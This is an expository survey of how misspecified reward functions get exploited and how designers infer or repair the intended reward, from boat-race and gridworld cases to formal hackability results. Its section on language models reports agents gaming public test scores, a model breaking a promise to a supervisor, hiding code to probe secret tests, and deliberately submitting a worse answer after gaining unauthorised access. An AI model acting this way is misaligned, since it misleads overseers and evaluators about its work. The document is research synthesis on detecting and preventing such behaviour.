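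Adding memory to the state does not help with the other four conditions. In the variance example, if the state records the first reward, a Markov reward can make the stakeholder's favourite plan the best one, but it still cannot express the full ordering. At a penalty of 3 points per unit of variance, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is below a guaranteed 0, so the stakeholder would turn down a chance of winning with no risk of loss. That looks more like a defect in the objective than in the theory of reward. The coin toss between two villages is harder to dismiss, since many people would call it the fair choice. Subramani and colleagues ask whether any reasonable objectives violate the axioms, but leave the question open.

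## How misspecified reward functions fail when they are optimised, 2016 to 2026

A reward function is misspecified if its ranking of trajectories differs from the stakeholder's. A designer may write a misspecified reward function even when another one would express the stakeholder's preference ordering. Designers often do this knowingly when the true reward is unknown or hard to measure, using a proxy reward such as clicks in place of users' satisfaction.

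The harm depends less on how many pairs of trajectories a reward function puts in the wrong order than on which ones. Suppose it ranks 1,000 possible trajectories perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are wrong, or 0.2%, and someone who checked 100 random pairs would have an 82% chance of finding no mistake. An agent that picked one trajectory at random would pick the worst 0.1% of the time. If it tried 100 random trajectories and kept the one with the highest return, it would keep the worst one 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 tries the figure is 63%, and a perfect optimiser would always choose the worst trajectory.

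Researchers use the term reward hacking for high return gained through behaviour that the stakeholder ranks low. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) traced some of it to Goodhart's law: an objective may seem to correlate closely with success at the task until an agent optimises it strongly, when the correlation breaks down. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a proxy as

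r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is a spurious feature that happens to earn reward, and α is the weight on the true part. Take α = 0.9. An output with q = 1 and s = 0 scores 0.9, while a worthless one with q = 0 and s = 10 scores 1. Among ordinary outputs, where s hardly varies, the proxy follows q closely. The wider the search, the more likely it is to find an output with an extreme s.

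### The boat race and other early cases

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% above that of human players. The learning algorithm succeeded at maximising the score, but the score ranked circling in the lagoon above finishing the race, the reverse of what the researchers wanted.

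*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) collected around 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down. If the blocks are equally tall, flipping the red block raises that face as high as stacking does, so both outcomes earn the same reward even though the designer strongly prefers stacking. Flipping is also easier. A fuller specification would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

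A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which its reward function ranked at least as high as walking. Another agent, trained on people's judgements of whether it had grasped an object, held its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward function learned from those judgements ranked this above a visible miss.

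The sliding robot exploited the simulator's physics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a more recent collection of cases, separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, because flawed rewards need to be replaced, while such environments usually need a bug fix or an explicit rule. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, since reward and environment define the task together. Krakovna and colleagues attribute bug cases to a false assumption, and argue that designers of a real traffic system could just as easily make one, such as assuming that its software has no security holes.

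An unexpected solution can be a good one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with a move that proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The surprise was welcome because the reward for winning ranked that game correctly.

### Kinds of error

Designers can get a ranking wrong in several ways, each with its own remedy.

| Error | Example for a self-driving car | What ends up ranked too high |
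|---|---|---|
| Missing term | Reward for speed, nothing for comfort | A fast drive with violent braking |
| Wrong weights | A crash counts −50 when the stakeholder's figure is −1,000 | A drive with a 10% risk of a crash |
| Poor measure of the right thing | Average speed of all cars in place of travel time | Holding one car back so that the others go faster |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured on motorways only | Pushing congestion onto side streets |
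| Means treated as an end | A bonus each time the car passes a checkpoint | Circling past the same checkpoint |

A missing term is mathematically the same as a term with a weight of zero, but it is harder to find because it isn't on the list of terms that a reviewer checks. *Specification gaming* makes a similar point about false assumptions, most of which are details that never occurred to the designer. The next section, on repairing rewards, gives an example in which nobody thought of the lava in a robot's path. Wrong weights can survive review too, and a later section describes published driving rewards that prefer a crash.

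*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with legal contracts, which routinely leave things out because completeness is costly or impossible. It concludes that researchers should expect the reward to diverge somewhat from what people want, and design with that in mind. Some narrow domains are exceptions, and Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where the reward is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player protects the queen only because doing so helps to win, so the reward function doesn't need a separate reward for keeping it.

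### Rewarding means as if they were ends

A designer who rewards a chess agent for keeping its queen confuses an instrumental goal, a means to something else, with a terminal goal, which is wanted for itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows with a three-state example that this confusion can produce the worst possible behaviour, even when people consider the rewarded behaviour useful.

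The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The stakeholder wants the highest average reward per step. An agent that always moves on achieves

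ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, this is about 0.97. Suppose a proxy gives 5, a twentieth of what it gives at the terminal goal, at the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under the proxy, always moving on earns an average of 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal forever earns 5 per step. Under the true reward, staying earns −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

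To state the general result, Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation β. Apart from a choice of scale and zero point, the proxy is

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward of a state and V is its value, meaning the reward to expect from that state onwards, relative to the average, under the best policy. However small the minimum β, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the proxy's best policy the worst one by the true reward.

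The danger arises when states with high reward are hard to revisit and some states that are valuable only as stepping stones are easy to stay in or return to. The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The player must use a ladder to reach a key, and getting the key completes the level, which can happen only once. Agents trained with a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward counts short periods of resisting a compulsion. Curing the patient would leave no compulsions to resist, so the therapist gets the highest return by repeating the first exercise forever.

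Potential-based shaping, described in the previous section, avoids this problem. An agent that stays in state s earns a shaping reward of γΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is zero without discounting and, with discounting, negative whenever the potential is positive. The theorem covers only the three-state example. For larger environments, Marklund and colleagues suggest the two features as a warning sign and leave a general result to later work.

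### When the reward omits something people care about

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses reward functions with missing terms. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase this reward.

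Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, on which revenue stays equal to engagement, diversity stays equal to well-being, and no attribute falls below 0.

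| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true utility rise together, because revenue and engagement are scarce and easy to increase. After the second row, every further gain in the proxy lowers the true utility. A designer who looked only at the early results would conclude that the proxy works.

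The general theorem shows that for any level of utility u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person below u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof considers the state with the highest proxy value among all attainable states worth at least u to the person. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly further frees resources that can be used to increase an attribute in the proxy, which raises the proxy value again. The proxy's maximum must therefore be at a state where utility is below u.

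This argument requires the proxy to stay fixed while the agent pushes it towards its limit. Reducing any attribute must also always free resources for others, which is untrue of the sum of squares once an attribute drops below 0, so in the example the damage stops at 14.1. Finally, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either unattainable or undesirable. This holds, for example, if utility and resource use both add up attribute by attribute, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. If people valued each extra unit of revenue equally, however much there already was, sacrificing everything else for it might never leave them worse off overall.

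Relaxing the assumptions also suggests two remedies. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. If people can replace the proxy at regular intervals, they can include whichever attributes matter most at the time. This produces steady gains as long as the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best attainable state, but they acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

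### More capable agents and nine proxies

The theorem implies that overoptimisation eventually occurs, but not how soon. To find out when real learning algorithms reach that point, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments, then measured their performance on the true reward, as defined by the researchers.

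In the traffic environment, the agent controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a motorway or where a road narrows from four lanes to one. In the COVID environment, it decides each day whether to raise, lower or maintain the level of social distancing for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river. In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

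In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They sorted the proxy rewards into those with wrong weights, those with poor measures (which they call ontological errors) and those with too narrow a scope.

| Environment | Proxy | Kind of error | Lower true reward in larger models? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
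| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed for commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
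| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger models achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of these five, the true reward fell sharply at a particular model size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

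The clearest example is a motorway merge in which models controlled some of the cars. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was high average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while larger models stopped their cars on the ramp. As an illustration, if 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, each with 1,500 metres to go, and the last car merges, all 21 might travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 60 seconds. If it stops instead, the other 20 might travel at 30 metres per second. The average speed then rises from 25 to 28.6 metres per second, because one stationary car barely lowers it. But if that car waits for an hour, the average commute grows from 60 seconds to more than three and a half minutes. A small model that never learns to stop its car on the ramp therefore does better on the intended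 goal.

In the COVID environment, larger models imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restriction low. But the true reward also counted the political harm of imposing restrictions without visible signs of infection. In the glucose environment, larger models gave more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers imagined a patient who wanted the lowest expected cost. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit justifies about 4,200 extra units, and the larger models' treatment cost more than it saved. Both results depend on whose preferences count, since a stakeholder who cared only about health would have preferred the larger models' treatment.

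The researchers also varied aspects of capability other than model size. In Riverraid, training for longer on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although using larger models had not lowered it. In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. More testing for infection in the COVID environment did likewise, but the true reward fell only slightly.

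A penalty for shooting in Riverraid worked well. It rewarded agents for surviving while firing as little as possible, and the more skilful agents also scored more points by getting further. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

A proxy can correlate strongly with the true reward and still be hacked. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 trajectories for agents both early and late in training. It was strongly positive in most cases, even where reward hacking occurred, and negative only for the average-speed proxy at the merge. Checking for correlation may therefore fail as a safeguard, because it covers only the trajectories that an agent already produces, which may not include the one that a better optimiser will find.

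They also tested whether software could flag harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. A perfect detector would always give a harmful policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, and guessing would do so half the time. Every detector they tried did so less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks.

The researchers chose the nine proxies themselves, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. But the experiments show that an agent may behave well under a proxy because its ability is limited, and may stop behaving well when somebody trains a larger model on the same reward.

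### When a proxy is hackable

A designer might therefore want a proxy that can never lead even a very capable agent astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of this property. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

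J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are an unhackable pair if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Ties are allowed, so the proxy may give two policies the same return when their true returns differ, as long as it never reverses the true order of any two policies.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans or doesn't clean each room. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Rounding can also cause such a reversal. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each causes no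 reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

These simplifications are no longer safe when the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1, but a value of 0 under the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning the attic if a coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 0.5 by both measures, so the proxy ranks this policy higher even though it is worse.

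Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is easier to follow if the agent may also pick a policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. Suppose neither reward function gives every policy the same return, and they never rank two policies in opposite orders. They then share a best policy and a worst one. Take any other policy, and suppose that by the true reward it is as good as following the best policy 30% of the time and the worst 70%, while by the proxy it is as good as a 50% mixture. A 40% mixture is then better than this policy by the true reward but worse by the proxy, which the assumption rules out. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy,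 so the rankings are identical.

The result still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning all those whose proxy return is within a small distance of the best, and when only policies that are nearly but not quite deterministic are considered. However, for any finite set of policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions, there is a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this exception in one of its guarantees, which covers only two policies: the best one for the repaired proxy and a reference policy.

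The definition is very strict, because it counts any reversal, however small. For example, a stakeholder might value a safe arrival at 10, a parked car at 0 and a crash at −1,000, while the proxy differs only in valuing a crash at −999. If the car can drive at various speeds, each with its own crash risk, the proxy wrongly ranks driving above parking when that risk is between 0.9901% and 0.9911%. This makes the pair hackable, although choosing such a drive over parking leaves the stakeholder worse off by at most about 0.01. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a later definition could ignore differences below some threshold.

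The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, even if no agent would ever find it while maximising the proxy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so leaving this possibility out of its reward does no harm.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". In experiments by Pan and colleagues, none of the nine proxies matched its true reward, but four did no harm as models grew. The theorem rules out a simplified reward that is safe under unlimited optimisation over all policies, but it does not establish how much optimisation a given proxy can withstand. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the policies or the optimisation, and validating a trained policy before deployment.

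### A wrong reward, or a right reward learned wrongly

An agent can behave badly even when its reward function is correct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Both behaviours earn the same return if the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, but the agent runs past the coin when it is somewhere else.

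This failure differs from the boat's in the return the agent earns under the written reward function. The boat's average return was higher than human players', so more training would only have made it circle more efficiently, and the remedy is to change the reward function. The agent that misses the coin earns no reward for doing so. Its reward function ranks the trajectories correctly, so the remedy is to train it on levels with the coin in different places.

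The two failures can also hide each other. On the motorway ramp, the smaller models failed to find the policy with the highest proxy return, which made the faulty reward look sound. An evaluator can therefore learn little about the reward function from one trained agent without knowing how well that agent optimised it.

### Reward hacking in language models

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model that edits the tests can get as much reward as one that solves the problem. Users also give language model agents scores to work towards, and such a score can be a faulty proxy for what the user wants even if no training takes place.

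Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often such agents take an optional shortcut. They asked seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to get the best score on a public test set in three kinds of prediction task. In one task, each record belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict includes an offset specific to that entity. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can score higher by looking up each entity's past values than by fitting the general pattern. The lookup fails on a hidden test set with new entities, where the general pattern still works and scores higher.

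Reward hacking occurred in 57.1% of runs, averaged over the verdicts of two language-model judges. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 50.0% for GPT-5.4 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, although more than half of Kimi's runs logged no experiments. The lookup task had the highest rate, 82.5%. The rate was 16.3% in a task where the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn.

In half of the runs, the instructions didn't mention validity. An agent told only to maximise a public score could reasonably regard the lookup as fair, so part of the 57.1% reflects a preference left out of the instructions. But in the other half, the instructions included a warning against exactly these shortcuts, which lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose slightly. Six of the seven agents showed in at least 88% of their hacked runs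 that they had recognised the problem.

Other measurements vary widely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. It also warns against combining different mechanisms, such as exploiting visible tests and manipulating the software that runs them, into one rate. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing the behaviour through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, apparently because hacking learned on one coding problem tends not to carry over to others in Qwen 3 models. It carried over much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. To avoid relying on judges, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding environments and detects their use automatically.

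While these studies record what agents do, Højmark and colleagues ask whether a model acts because it expects a grader to reward it, a tendency they call reward-seeking. A model that isn't reward-seeking can still hack a reward out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests. A reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards the right things.

To tell the motives apart, the researchers change what a model believes by training it on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They train one copy on documents in which graders prefer one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the graders' style more often than the second uses that same style, the model sides with graders over users. The researchers swap both preferences because a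 model that learned only what graders like might assume that users like it too.

The method was applied to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late versions. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

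In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. When the late version had learned from the documents that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

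Training that rewards hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the test files. The model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for its original.

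The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. They did test the method on models deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified whom each model was trained to please.

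Newer models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent research group, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

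As in the coin case, training cannot distinguish reward-seeking from the intended aim when both earn the same return. More varied training is the usual remedy, but it may not work here. Moving the coin away from the end of the level makes the two aims in the coin case earn different returns, whereas a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns full reward on every new task.

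## Treating a written reward function as evidence and repairing it, 2017 to 2026

Most of the agents in the previous section maximised a reward function exactly as written, even in situations its designer had never considered. An agent can instead treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, and work out the rest from the circumstances in which the designer wrote it or by asking further questions.

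*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. Alice expects the robot to meet grass and dirt paths, so her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thought of lava and included no penalty for it, so a robot that maximises her reward function may drive into lava when it meets some. But a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested the robot, so her reward function is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

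### From one written reward to many candidates

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the environment they have in mind. If the designer's true reward is r\*, the probability that they write a proxy r̃ for a test environment M is proportional to

exp(β × J)

where J is the expected true return, in M, of an agent that optimises r̃. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 every proxy is equally likely, and as β grows, the designer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction: the probability of a candidate true reward, given the proxy, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy.

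Suppose Alice's test environment has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. For simplicity, suppose she can write only two reward functions, one favouring each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot over dirt. Each dirt cell is worth −1 to her. If each grass cell is worth −2, the true return is −6 for the dirt route and −8 for the grass route. With β = 1, the probability that she writes the function favouring dirt is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 0.88. If each grass cell is worth only −1, the grass route has a true return of −4, and the probability falls to 0.12.

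Later the robot can reach a target by crossing two dirt cells and one lava cell, or by a detour over six dirt cells. The table shows four candidates for Alice's true reward, all equally likely beforehand. Two of them make lava valuable, because unfamiliar terrain could also be good.

| Grass cell | Lava cell | Probability of writing this proxy | Probability of the candidate afterwards | Return through lava | Return of the detour |
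|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | 0.88 | 0.44 | −12 | −6 |
| −2 | +10 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 8 | −6 |
| −1 | −10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −12 | −6 |
| −1 | +10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 8 | −6 |

Alice's choice raises the probability that she dislikes grass more than dirt from 50% to 88%. The probability that she dislikes lava stays at 50%, because neither test route contained any.

Real designers can choose among a vast number of reward functions, and the exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations. In one, the robot works out how it would behave in the test environment under the written reward and treats this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times. It then applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to these demonstrations.

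### Planning cautiously

If a robot maximises the average return over the candidate reward functions, its uncertainty about lava doesn't change its behaviour. In the example, the lava route averages −2 and the detour −6, so the robot crosses the lava, as it would under Alice's reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample candidates and choose the trajectory whose lowest return across the sample is highest. The lava route's lowest return is −12, so the robot takes the detour.

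Adding a constant to all of a candidate's returns doesn't change how it ranks trajectories, but it can change which trajectory has the best worst case across candidates. Suppose we shift each candidate's returns so that the lava route always scores 0. The detour then scores 6 if lava is bad and −14 if it is good. The detour's worst case is now lower than the lava route's, so the robot drives into the lava. In a preliminary comparison, the best results came from giving the average features of the test environment a value of zero, so that the robot falls back on situations like those its designer had in mind. It also helped to take the worst case separately at each step, because then no single sampled candidate has to assign low rewards to every terrain.

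This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold.

### What the lava experiments tested

The researchers tested the method in gridworlds and counted how often the robot entered lava, which covered 5% of the test map. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In another version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

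A harder version had no lava indicator. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before, because many weightings fitted the training terrain and some penalised lava. When the reward instead used the output of a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and targets, both robots did worse. The classifier assigned each lava cell to one of these known categories, sometimes labelling it a target.

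The researchers drew some of these reward functions at random and chose the others themselves, rather than asking people to write them. Every reward was linear in its features. The experiments therefore show that caution works in small worlds given a plausible proxy, but they don't test whether people write proxies the way the formula assumes.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked 30 people to set reward weights for a gridworld and 60 people to set them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant wrote one reward function for all the environments and also a separate one for each, which the researchers combined by the same kind of inference. Writing them separately took 51.4% less time on average and, in new environments, reduced the shortfall from the best possible return by 69.8%. In the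 gridworld, even a single reward function written for all environments worked better when the researchers treated it as evidence. But they had shown participants the trajectory to aim for, so the studies provide little evidence about wishes that a designer hasn't thought of.

### Asking the designer for more

A written reward mainly shows which behaviour is best in the test environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 non-stop daytime flight, and never notices that the reward leaves out her preference against overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer that the $7 flight was the best available, but not how she ranks the others.

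The remedy is to have Alice choose between two reward functions, one that would result in a $6 overnight flight and one that would result in an $8 daytime flight. If she picks the second, avoiding the overnight flight must be worth at least $2 to her. The method selects the question that should give the most information about the true reward. In one test, as few as five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. However, the simulated designers answered according to the formula the method assumes, so the test measured how well the method works when that formula is right.

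### What the designer expected to happen

Designers can also be wrong about how the world works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) define misspecification in terms of the designer's expectations, which are bounds on how often the agent visits certain states. For instance, the designer may expect the agent never to enter lava, or to reach the target with more than zero probability. A reward function satisfies its designer if every policy they think the agent might adopt would meet all their expectations in the world as they picture it. It is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the actual world breaks one of them. This standard is looser than matching a preference ordering because it ignores differences between policies that meet all the expectations.

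In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, but the designer has confused the two, so any reward that looks right to the designer leads the agent to the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no single true reward for inverse reward design to find. But the example works only because the agent can't act in the end states, so all the reward must come from pressing switches. A reward for arriving in the safe state would be correct under both the designer's beliefs and the actual wiring, and *Inverse Reward Design* does attach rewards to states.

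The more useful part of the proposal is its method for choosing what to ask the designer. The agent lists the states that no optimal policy visits in the designer's model of the world, which the designer may want it to avoid, and the states that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals. It then looks for a policy that avoids the first list and visits the second, and asks about particular states only when it can't find one. Lava that Alice believed unreachable would go on the first list, so the robot would ask before crossing it.

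In five kinds of gridworld with up to 144 cells, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average. A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but the comparison is weak because this version skipped the probabilistic inference, gave fixed rewards and penalties to the states on the two lists, and could not ask questions. The new method also received the designer's mistaken model of the world as an input, which a real agent would have to learn.

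### Repairing a reward with comparisons

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, first published in October 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the designer's reasoning aside and correct the reward function after seeing what it produces. They write the repaired reward as

r̂ = r_proxy + g

where g is a correction for each step, which a neural network learns. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations, and the network learns g again from all the comparisons so far.

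The comparisons alone don't determine g, because a wrong ranking can be fixed by raising the preferred trajectory's reward or lowering the rejected one's. The method therefore adds two penalties, which fade as evidence accumulates. The first discourages corrections to trajectories that the proxy already ranked correctly. The second applies to pairs the proxy ranked wrongly and discourages raising the preferred trajectory's reward, so the network mostly lowers the rejected one's.

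For example, suppose a proxy gives four routes A, B, C and D the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1. The stakeholder likes B best and C second best, and the reference policy takes C. The agent takes A, but the stakeholder prefers C. Lowering A below C makes the agent choose B next, so it reaches the best route after one comparison. Raising C above A would have left the agent on C. The method can also get stuck. If D were the best route and B the second best, the agent would move from A to B, and the stakeholder would prefer B to C. Since the proxy already ranks B above C, its rewards would not change and the agent would never try D.

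The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a gridworld where an agent must water tomatoes but can earn reward at a sprinkler that only makes them look watered. In the glucose task they treated the patient's health as the true objective and cost as the proxy, the reverse of the previous section's case.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Comparisons per round | Comparisons in two rounds |
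|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | Rewards the sprinkler | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of commuting time | 361 | 722 |
| Glucose | Cost in place of health | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic | No political cost | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, reward repair outperformed every baseline in all the environments except traffic, where it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. The other baselines included learning a correction without the two penalties, and optimising the original proxy while staying close to the reference policy. With nine runs per method, in every environment except traffic, repair was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round.

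Learning a reward function from scratch was also less stable. In the tomato gridworld, after 1,800 comparisons, the learned function rewarded every step spent on a tomato cell, although only the first visit waters the tomato, so the agent stayed on one cell. A written proxy helps because it already contains much of the information that the comparisons would otherwise have to provide. When the researchers replaced the proxy with a random reward function, repair failed to reach near-optimal performance in the gridworld, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases. Using a random reference policy made little difference.

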